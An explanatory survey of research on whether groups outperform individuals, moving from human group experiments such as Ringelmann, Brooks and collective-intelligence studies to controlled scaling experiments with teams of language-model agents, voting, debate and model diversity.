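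In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that Hong and Page's theorem needs an additional assumption about solutions of equal value. She argued that even the corrected version is trivial, because if somebody can always improve any solution short of the best, a group that contains everybody will obviously reach the best. She also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations did well because they were random, not because they were diverse.

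Daniel Singer replied to the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diversity did explain the simulated groups' success. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that year that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page had given neighbouring solutions unrelated random values, so an agent that did well on one problem had little expertise that carried over to others. When Grim and colleagues made the values vary more smoothly, groups of the best agents could do better than groups chosen at random.

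Thompson is right that the theorem does not establish a general advantage of diversity over ability. However, its comparison with a team of identical agents is less artificial for AI than for people, since developers often run many copies of their best model. In that case, adding a weaker but different model may help more than adding another copy. The benefit depends on the group recognising a better solution, which Hong and Page assume everyone can do without effort. If the agents had to vote on which solution was better, ten copies of A could outvote B.

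### Machines that build machines

Another theorem concerns whether machines need one another to build their successors. The Knight-Darwin law in biology holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves a similar law for hypothetical machines that know only true things and everything that follows logically from them.

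The proof measures a machine's intelligence using a ranking of computer programs. A program that prints nothing has rank 0. A program that prints only ranked programs has the lowest rank above all of theirs. A program that goes on forever printing programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore has an infinite rank. A machine's score is the lowest rank above those of all the programs it knows to have a rank.

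Suppose that machine X builds machine Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The argument then runs as follows:

1. X can use Y's code to write a program that prints every ranked program Y would ever name.
2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything on this list has a rank, so the new program has one too.
3. The new program's rank equals Y's score, so X's score must be higher than Y's.

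Each machine built this way therefore has a lower rank than its maker. Ranks cannot fall for ever, even if they start infinite, so the line of machines must eventually end.

The law does not apply if two machines each write part of their successor's code and keep that part secret from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, though both may trust the result. Alexander takes this as a reason to study groups of machines. But if a single ancestor built both machines and can work out the successor's code and truthfulness, the successor still scores lower than that ancestor.

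The theorem also gives no reason to think that two machines will build a better successor than one. Working together only removes a condition of the proof, and a single machine can remove it too, by building a successor that it cannot prove truthful. AI developers already build systems without such proofs. The theorem also doesn't limit how many generations a line can last, since a machine with an infinite score can have any finite number of descendants before the line ends. Alexander accepts that the scores measure only one kind of intelligence, based on mathematical knowledge, and that each successor could be faster than its maker and better at practical problems.

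## Experiments and records from human groups

Research on how much people gain by working together began with a simple physical task. In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard men pulled on a rope alone and in groups. The larger the group, the less each man contributed, a pattern that psychologists now call the Ringelmann effect. The middle column below gives the best-known figures from Ringelmann's 1913 report, and the last column multiplies them by the size of the group:

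| People pulling | Force per person | Total, in people pulling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 |
| 4 | 77% | 3.08 |
| 6 | 63% | 3.78 |
| 7 | 56% | 3.92 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.92 |

Eight men pulled no harder than seven. At about four times the strength of one man, the group had reached a practical ceiling.

### Lost effort and lost coordination

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus its "process losses", which come in two kinds. Motivation losses occur when people try less hard because others share the work. Coordination losses occur when people do their best but their efforts don't fit together, as when they pull on a rope at different moments.

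In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated the effects of lower effort and poor coordination in groups by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones, so the researchers could make a student who was shouting alone believe that others were shouting too. Students who believed they were in a group of six shouted at 74% of their solo level. Real groups of six produced only 36% of the sound that their members could make separately. Lower effort accounts for the drop to 74%, and poor coordination roughly halved what remained. Even with full effort, a group of six would have made only about as much noise as three people.

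### Brooks's count of links

Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if each of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of links between them is

n(n − 1)/2

Growing a team from 10 people to 100 increases the number of links between pairs of people 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950. New members also need training, which takes time from people who already know the work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

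How many links a team needs depends on its task. Woolley distinguishes pooled, sequential and reciprocal work in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*. In pooled work, such as a book with 100 chapters by 100 people, the writers can work separately and deal only with the editor, which takes 100 links. In sequential work, such as an assembly line, each person hands work to the next, so 100 people need 99 links. Brooks's count applies in full only to reciprocal work, in which anyone's choice may affect everyone else's. For example, when a group fills in a sudoku with several solutions, each number one person enters restricts what the others can enter.

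A hierarchy reduces the number of links, as it did in the archive example. Suppose 100 people form ten teams of ten, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives. There are 450 links inside the teams and 45 between representatives, or 495 in all, a tenth of the original number.

Using fewer links loses information, because the 45 links between representatives replace 4,500 direct links between members of different teams, or 100 each. If each of those 100 pairs would have exchanged one page of notes, the two representatives would have to exchange 100 pages or leave most of them out. Messages between ordinary members of different teams also pass through two representatives, and each retelling can lose information, as in Williamson's model of a company.

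### Larger teams on a realistic task

As a team grows, members put in less effort, there are more links between them, and the benefits of cooperation change, so the net effect is hard to predict. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect with 47 teams of one to 32 people. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012 and map the damage they described. Team members could talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

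People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people who worked alone. They also spent about half as much time classifying damage reports, the harder part of the job, and more time throwing out irrelevant tweets. Many complained that their teams were too big. The larger teams still produced better maps, so Brooks's warning did not hold at any size up to 32. After one hour, the largest teams roughly matched a group of volunteers who had mapped the same typhoon over 12 hours in 2012.

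A team of 32 should beat one person, since it has 32 times the labour. Mao and colleagues therefore compared real teams with artificial ones, which they made by combining the reports of people who had worked alone. They scored each map from 0 to 1, rewarding the discovery of real events and penalising false or repeated ones. Small real teams generally did worse than artificial teams of the same size, but real teams of 16 or more did better, averaging 0.535 compared with 0.348 for artificial teams of at least 16.

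The separate workers together found more of the real events, but nobody corrected their mistakes and repetitions, while members of real teams could see and fix each other's entries. This difference partly explains why the comparison favours cooperation. A good editor working on the separate workers' combined reports might have removed much of the real teams' advantage. That arrangement would have been a small hierarchy, with independent workers below and a checker above. There were only four teams of each of the largest sizes, so the exact scores are uncertain.

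### Groups against their best members

A manager who can identify the best person for a job may not need a group. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of three with individuals on a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and the assignments had to follow rules such as "B and E must be neighbors". The easier versions had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

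In the first phase of the experiment, 1,200 people solved puzzles alone, which showed who was good at them. In the second phase, 196 groups and 234 individuals completed puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The researchers then drew sets of three individuals at random and picked the one who had scored highest in the first phase, as a manager might. Groups found better solutions than a randomly chosen individual, but slightly worse ones than the person picked from each set of three.

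On the hardest puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and achieved more quality per minute than any of the selected individuals. On easy puzzles they were less efficient. Almaatouq and colleagues traced the difference to delays that stayed about the same at every level of difficulty. Groups kept exploring after finding their best solution and took longer to agree on an answer, but on hard puzzles they made up for this by reaching good solutions sooner. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

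The efficiency result measures elapsed time, but a group of three uses three people's time. Per hour of labour, one capable person was still the better choice. A group makes sense here when the answer is urgent or when nobody knows who the capable person is.

Whether harder tasks favour groups also depends on the task and on how people communicate. *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) gave similar puzzles to 85 people, with the groups on video calls instead of text chat. Groups did better than individuals on easy puzzles and seemed to do worse on hard ones, though the difference on hard puzzles fell just short of statistical significance. The sample was little more than half the planned size, and the hard puzzles had only eight students and eight rules, so the study is weak evidence against the earlier result.

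*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence, from 1,231 people who worked on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of individuals in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Greater difficulty again helped groups with the room puzzle but hurt them in Whac-a-Mole.

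The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could recognise a correct answer. Groups did well at making words from a set of letters, because anyone can tell whether a word is real, and members can search separately and pool what they find. They did not beat the best individual at writing advertisements, where members could argue at length about which version was better. Groups also had an advantage on tasks with clearly separate parts. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions a similar contrast from 1938, when the psychologist Thorndike found that groups outperformed individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

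*Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) cites an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan in which groups made more accurate decisions about monetary policy than individuals, and took no longer. Adding a person to a group helps most when that person knows something the others don't. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks* (2020), people with only general training identified species better with a partner trained for that job than alone or with each other.

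### A general intelligence of groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups, testing 699 people in two studies.

In one study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in their scores, and it predicted their results at checkers with a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the factor explained 44% of the variation.

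Across both studies, the group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly (0.26) with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

The 43% is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis covered only five tasks, and the leading factor among five tasks has to explain at least 20% of the variation even if the tasks are unrelated. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, which is enough by itself to produce about 42%. A stricter method that Woolley and colleagues also used gives 31%. Based on each task's correlation with the factor, it accounts for about 74% of the variation in solving visual puzzles but only 14% in brainstorming.

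Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was insufficient. They found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and two statistical problems may have inflated even this. Some groups may have barely tried, and a group that makes no effort scores badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. The data also came in clusters, which can have a similar effect. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé says that group performance depends on too many things, including leadership and communication, for one factor to predict it.

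Woolley and two colleagues defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a much larger analysis, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted the factor best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group.

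Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the 22 studies all came from one research team and used that team's tests, and that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which had conflicting results. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one, though the sample is small for such a comparison. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, reports that groups working online may not show the factor at all. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), two of whom belonged to the original team, have since moved some way towards a more complicated account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, they re-examined the same 1,356 groups and found that a hierarchy of three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data well.

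The case that groups have some general ability is reasonable for puzzles with definite answers and weak for planning, negotiation and creative work. Even if this general factor were well established, we could infer little from it about ceilings, because it compares groups only with other groups. The highest-scoring group in a study could still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

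### Kasparov against the World

Laboratory groups are small, and their members usually meet only once. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against the World, a team anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had about a day per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes.

The World was more organised than a simple vote. Four young players, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, served as coaches and recommended moves. Participants debated the recommendations on a public forum, where strong players posted detailed analysis. Krush, who was 15, became the team's unofficial leader. Her suggestion for the tenth move took the game out of known theory, and she and other analysts kept a growing record of possible continuations.

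The game lasted four months, and Kasparov said it had taken more effort than any other he had played. The World reached a complicated endgame with real chances of a draw. Near the end, Krush's recommendation for one move reached the website late, and the voters chose another. The World resigned four moves later, though its position may already have been lost before that vote.

Most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov. Many must have followed the analysts, so the 50,000 votes represented far fewer independent opinions. By Condorcet's theorem, adding amateurs would have made the vote less accurate on moves that most of them got wrong. The analysts let voters choose between a few explained moves instead of having to find a good one themselves. This probably helped much more than the number of votes did.

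The World team played far better than its coaches alone could have been expected to. But this was only one game, and the World discussed its moves in public, which gave Kasparov an advantage. The result suggests that an organised group can come close to an exceptional individual on a task that is hard to divide, and that the group's performance can depend on one person's message arriving on time.

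### Large and small teams in science

Science provides far more data than chess, although nobody assigns scientists to teams at random. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They examined how later authors cited each item to find out whether large and small teams produce different kinds of work.

Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper or its sources. If 60 cite only the paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources, the paper's score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. A high score means later authors treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing what came before. Wu and colleagues call such work disruptive. A low score means the paper developed an existing line of research.

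Small teams tended to produce more disruptive papers than large teams, which tended to develop existing ideas. As team size rose from one person to 50, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking. Most of this effect remained in comparisons of the same people on smaller and larger teams, so more original scientists preferring to work alone cannot fully explain it.

The measure has weaknesses. A paper with a long list of sources tends to score lower because later authors are more likely to cite at least one of them, so part of the difference may reflect longer reference lists. Large teams may also take on projects meant to develop an idea, such as building a detector to test a prediction. That work may be just as valuable, and impossible for a small team. Still, the study suggests that bigger teams differ from smaller ones in more than ability. A hierarchy might therefore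 help a great deal with developing ideas and much less with finding new ones.

### Organisations as superhuman agents

AI Impacts treats organisations as existing examples of superhuman intelligence. A hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one of its doctors, and even making a pencil requires more skills than one person could easily learn. Groups also gain when members reject one another's bad suggestions and learn what others have already worked out. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, the suggestions that groups rejected on the hardest problems were usually wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

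A reader commenting on the article objects that corporations are not superintelligences. When a top chess program seems to make a mistake, an amateur should assume that the program has calculated further ahead. Nobody has that much confidence in corporations, which often persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price may jump on the day it fires its chief executive because investors already knew about the problem.

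AI Impacts replies that corporations may still be useful examples of powerful agents that people try to control. The two points are compatible, because an organisation can far exceed any person in the range and amount of its work and still make individual mistakes that a sensible employee would have avoided. Human organisations therefore show that combining agents can raise capability well above the level of one member, but not that the result is better at everything. Their success also doesn't imply steady returns to size, since research productivity has fallen as the number of researchers has grown.

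### What would be different for machines

AI agents could avoid some of the losses in human groups. Copies of a model don't need the training that slows the projects Brooks describes. Agents with the same goal would have no reason to leave the work to others or to choose the easy parts, as people did in the typhoon experiment. In the shouting experiment, a shared goal would have removed the loss of effort but not the loss of coordination, which was larger. But copies don't automatically share a goal. If developers reward each agent for its own results, the agents may compete or leave shared work undone.

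Faster communication would let a team grow larger before it needed a hierarchy, but would not remove the need. In a fully connected team of n members, each member has n − 1 links, so agents that handle messages 100 times as fast as people could form a team about 100 times as large before communication took up the same share of their time.

Copies of an agent tend to share blind spots, so they would gain less from correcting one another than the typhoon teams did. They would also lack the different training that helped the pairs in the species experiment. Copying would not make it easier to recognise a good advertisement, or to divide a puzzle in which every choice affects the rest, because those difficulties come from the task. It is less clear whether machines have any equivalent of reading emotions or taking turns in conversation.

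AI Impacts adds that designers can take an AI system apart and recombine its modules, which nobody can do with a person. The failures of human organisations therefore do not set an upper limit on what groups of machines could do.

No record of human groups tests the central claim behind recursive combination, that each new level gains as much as the last. Suppose a group of ten does three times as well as one person by some measure. If the gain repeated, ten such groups would do nine times as well as one person, and ten groups of groups would do 27 times as well. To test this, researchers would have to give the same kind of work to individuals, groups, and groups of groups, and compare the gain at each step. The experiments on people described above stop at one level, with at most 32 members. Armies, companies and governments have many levels, but they usually added people, money and equipment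 along with each one, and nobody ran a matching organisation without the extra level. Their history is consistent with equal gains at every level, with gains that shrink quickly, or with upper levels that only keep the lower ones from interfering with each other.

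## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can run exact copies of one AI agent alone and in teams, with the same instructions and the same amount of computing, which is impossible with people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of this kind. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and a later one covers 260. Each configuration combines one of nine language models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of five ways of organising the work, on one of six benchmarks.

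### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim and colleagues compared these arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything in sequence.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a final step strings their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among the others, then checks and merges their results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
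- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator divides the work, but the others can also message each other.

Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had a smaller budget. The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
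|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Centralised teams did best at financial analysis, raising the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in turn and covered less.

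The Minecraft tasks were mostly short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

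The average effect of using a team was −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team. This average is a poor predictor of the effect on any particular task, because it combines very large gains with very large losses.

### How far the general rules hold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the success rate of any configuration. When a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, the formula predicts that adding agents tends to make results worse. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 63% of the time cannot improve by 80%, but that doesn't explain why a team would do worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that coordination uses the same amount of the budget however little there is left to gain.

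The threshold fits five of the six rows in the table, all except office tasks. It also correctly sorted 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, although each pairing used only 20 tasks, so each success rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The coefficient that survives their strictest tests shows only that teams succeed more often on tasks where a single agent also succeeds more often. The coefficient that describes the threshold, which measures how much less useful extra agents become as the single agent improves, narrowly misses significance after a correction for testing many coefficients at once.

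Another well-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how many answers were wrong. Average failure rates differed far less, at 53.4% of tasks for a single agent, 53.7% for a centralised team and 63.0% for an independent team, which is 1.2 times the single agent's rate. Once the formula accounts for the other measurements, error amplification has no significant effect on success.

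The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the measurements of messages, overhead and redundancy add very little. The full formula is better at ranking. On the benchmarks used to fit it, it picks the best of the five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it predicts success rates poorly on a new benchmark. The study is strong evidence that the same team can help greatly with one task and do serious harm on another, but weak evidence for any exact threshold.

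### Many attempts at one answer

The independent teams never voted or chose between their answers, so the study leaves out the simplest way to use many agents, which is to let each attempt the whole problem and then select one result. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, this is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. It keeps rising towards 100% as long as p is above zero.

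Choosing the most common answer can fail even when some attempts are right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of attempts grows. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one. This share can include questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over hundreds of different answers, a large vote will still pick the right one. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) reports this effect in very small models, which did better at voting on open-ended questions than predicted by a theory that treats all wrong answers as the same.

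A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, avoids the problem because a single right answer is enough. An imperfect checker brings back a limit. Suppose the model is right 5% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer, but also one wrong answer in ten. Only 34% of the answers it accepts will be right, however many attempts the model makes. If it accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, 84% will be right. A better checker can therefore improve results more than any number of extra agents.

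Repeated sampling is also a fairer baseline for judging teams. A debate among five agents uses many times as much computing as one quick answer, so beating that answer doesn't show that the agents gained anything from talking. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat several separate samples. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five 74.7%.

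Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the average does not represent the whole field. Most of them also tested reasoning questions, where every agent sees the same material. But in a new experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with an 8-billion-parameter model, debate again had no clear advantage over voting with equal compute. Debate also made agents agree too readily. Five agents that debated were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that did not communicate.

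### Evidence split between agents

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested debate on a task in which five agents with different evidence had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six clues that favoured the right one. The agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time by debating and only 7.7% by voting, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A single agent that saw every clue was right 92.5% of the time.

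Together, the agents had enough information to find the answer, but they shared all their private clues in only 6% of cases. When an agent's four teammates all named the wrong candidate, it switched away from that candidate only 4% of the time. The agents were free to pass on everything they knew, unlike the groups in the archive example, which had to fit their answers on one page.

Ferreira found that teams of small models could sometimes solve tasks whose evidence was too long for any one member's memory. How well a single model could relay several facts predicted whether its team would succeed. Debate and repeated revision did not beat voting with the same amount of compute. The experiments suggest that a team can exceed the limits of one agent's memory, but only if its members are good at relaying facts.

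### How gains change with team size

In an early test of very large teams, published in 2024, Chen Qian and colleagues used a system called MacNet to arrange more than a thousand agents in a network where work flowed in one direction and each agent received messages only from its neighbours. As agents were added, quality followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and finally levelling off. The models were far weaker than today's, so the curve is a poor guide to where current teams would level off. The test did show that limiting which agents communicate with each other can keep a very large team from being overwhelmed by messages.

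Later studies tried to explain the levelling-off. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* extends the formula for the effective number of agents by letting the correlation ρ fall as the team grows. For a team of N agents it becomes

ρ = c / N^β

where c and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same and the effective number of agents can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, roughly as N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team. With c at 0.5, the effective numbers are:

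| Agents | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 11 | 667 |

The experiments used up to 30 agents, mostly copies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the agents debated, β was close to 0. The effective number of agents, measured by the diversity of their answers, was about 1.8 for 30 debaters on arithmetic problems and 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. When agents worked on the arithmetic problems without seeing one another's answers, β was about 0.25, and 30 agents had an effective number of up to six. With a β of 0.25, doubling the effective number eventually takes 16 times as many agents.

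Low diversity is not always bad, since agents that all give the right answer also count as one effective agent. A second measure, based on whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions, avoids this problem and gave a β near 0 in every condition. The paper calls this a hard ceiling, but it applies to one combination of model, task and discussion rules, so a different team might exceed it. Tests with 30 agents also cannot prove that β is exactly 0. If β were 0.05, there would be no ceiling, but doubling the effective number of agents would take about a million times as many agents, so the practical limit would be much the same.

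The same experiments included a control for the content of the debate. Before trying again, some agents saw only their own earlier answer, and others saw answers to unrelated questions. Trying again under these conditions raised accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points, and accuracy after real debate differed by at most three points. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore seems to come from answering a second time.

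In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds, after which the first copy gave the final answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were never more accurate in a team than alone. For models with 70 or 72 billion, accuracy often rose as agents were added and then fell. Larger teams produce longer conversations, which can be hard for models to follow, so they repeated the test with meaningless filler that made every conversation equally long. The same pattern appeared. In abstract algebra, two agents scored 60.8%, four scored 72.5% and eight scored 64.7%.

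These percentages come from 17 questions, each asked three times, so the gap between four agents and eight is four answers out of 51. That is too few to establish the best team size for algebra. Larger falls are more convincing, such as those in the logical subjects, where one model lost 27 points between one agent and eight. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small test with up to nine agents. An older Gemini model did best with seven, while debates between copies of a stronger model did best with fewer.

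Kim and colleagues also found that the number of turns a team took grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. With a fixed budget, each agent's share of the reasoning soon becomes very small as the team grows, and they conclude that teams face a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents. This is only a practical ceiling, since a larger budget would raise it. They fitted the curve to teams of at most four, so their estimates for larger teams are extrapolations.

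### Mixing different models

If shared mistakes limit a team, adding a different model should help more than adding another copy of the same one. Yang, Qu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), using seven benchmarks and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral). When identical agents voted, accuracy soon levelled off as more were added, while two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Giving agents different personalities and areas of expertise also helped, though usually less. When 16 agents voted on school mathematics problems, these differences raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%.

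Yang and colleagues explain this by counting "effective channels", or separate lines of reasoning. In their model, each new channel removes at least a fraction α of the remaining uncertainty on average, so after K channels at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty is left. If α is 0.3, five channels leave at most 17% and ten leave at most 3%. Diversity delays saturation by adding channels, but the gains must still shrink because there is only a finite amount of uncertainty to remove.

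That last limit matters less in mathematics, where the problem statement usually determines the answer, as a number determines its prime factors. Agents that fail there need more reasoning rather than more information, and extra agents can supply it.

Evidence on combining different models is also mixed. *The Ringelmann Effect* found that, of the teams it tested, only mixed ones got past the ceiling for identical agents. But when Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, and debating teams gained just two points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models whose mistakes overlapped less, but their votes were hardly more accurate. Combining models that make different mistakes helps only if the weaker model is good enough and the team can tell which one is right.

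### Teams of newer models

Most of these experiments used models more than a year old, and few trained agents to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which share files and a message board. During training, every agent received credit for the whole team's result, and a time limit rewarded working in parallel.

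They compared teams of different sizes with two other ways to use a similar amount of computing. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the eight-hire team. In the second, eight agents worked separately and another copy chose the best result. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | One agent | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | One agent, longer work | Eight separate attempts |
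|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Hard software fixes | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The best team size depends on the task. Results on professional work improved with every increase in team size, results on proofs and software fixes got worse with eight hires, and no team beat a single agent on command-line tasks. Separate attempts did best at web search, where one of the eight attempts often found the answer and the selector could identify it. On the tasks where the eight-hire team beat a single agent, letting the single agent work longer produced about four-fifths of the team's gain.

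The team's clearest advantage was speed. It took a third as long as the agent that worked longer, with about the same average score, and a little over half as long as the separate attempts. On research and engineering problems that ran for up to 12 hours, though, teams with two or four hires scored only about one point higher than a single agent, and the team with eight hires scored slightly lower.

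Extra agents also added more output when the task allowed different approaches. By the fitted curves, eight hires wrote 3.9 times as much code as one on open-ended tasks, but only 1.9 times as much when they had to match a fixed specification. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the chief executive's contribution distorts the comparison a little. Still, large teams may look inefficient partly because they don't have enough to do.

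Fewer results are available for the strongest commercial models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic reported that a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent scored 83.7% and a team scored 86.6%. For the later Mythos 5, the company's *System Card* gives 88.0% for a single agent and 93.3% for a team. According to the newsletter Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released*, teams also had the best scores for any given waiting time. These comparisons do not hold total computing equal, so some of the gain may come from the teams using more computing.

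*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6.1 Sol in which agents tried to design power systems at the lowest cost. In eight cases based on current conditions, a single agent and a team reached the same cost in five, and the team's plan was slightly more expensive in the other three. If a single agent finds a plan close to the cheapest possible, a team can barely improve on it.

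### Whether stronger models still need teams

Better models could make teams unnecessary by doing the whole job alone. A simple mathematical model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how discussion might even make them less accurate. Suppose in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one 30% of the time, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. Accuracy then moves towards 75%, where the two kinds of switch balance. Agents who start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, but agents who start at 90% fall to 84%. The model assumes the switching rates stay fixed, but a more capable agent would probably abandon right answers less often.

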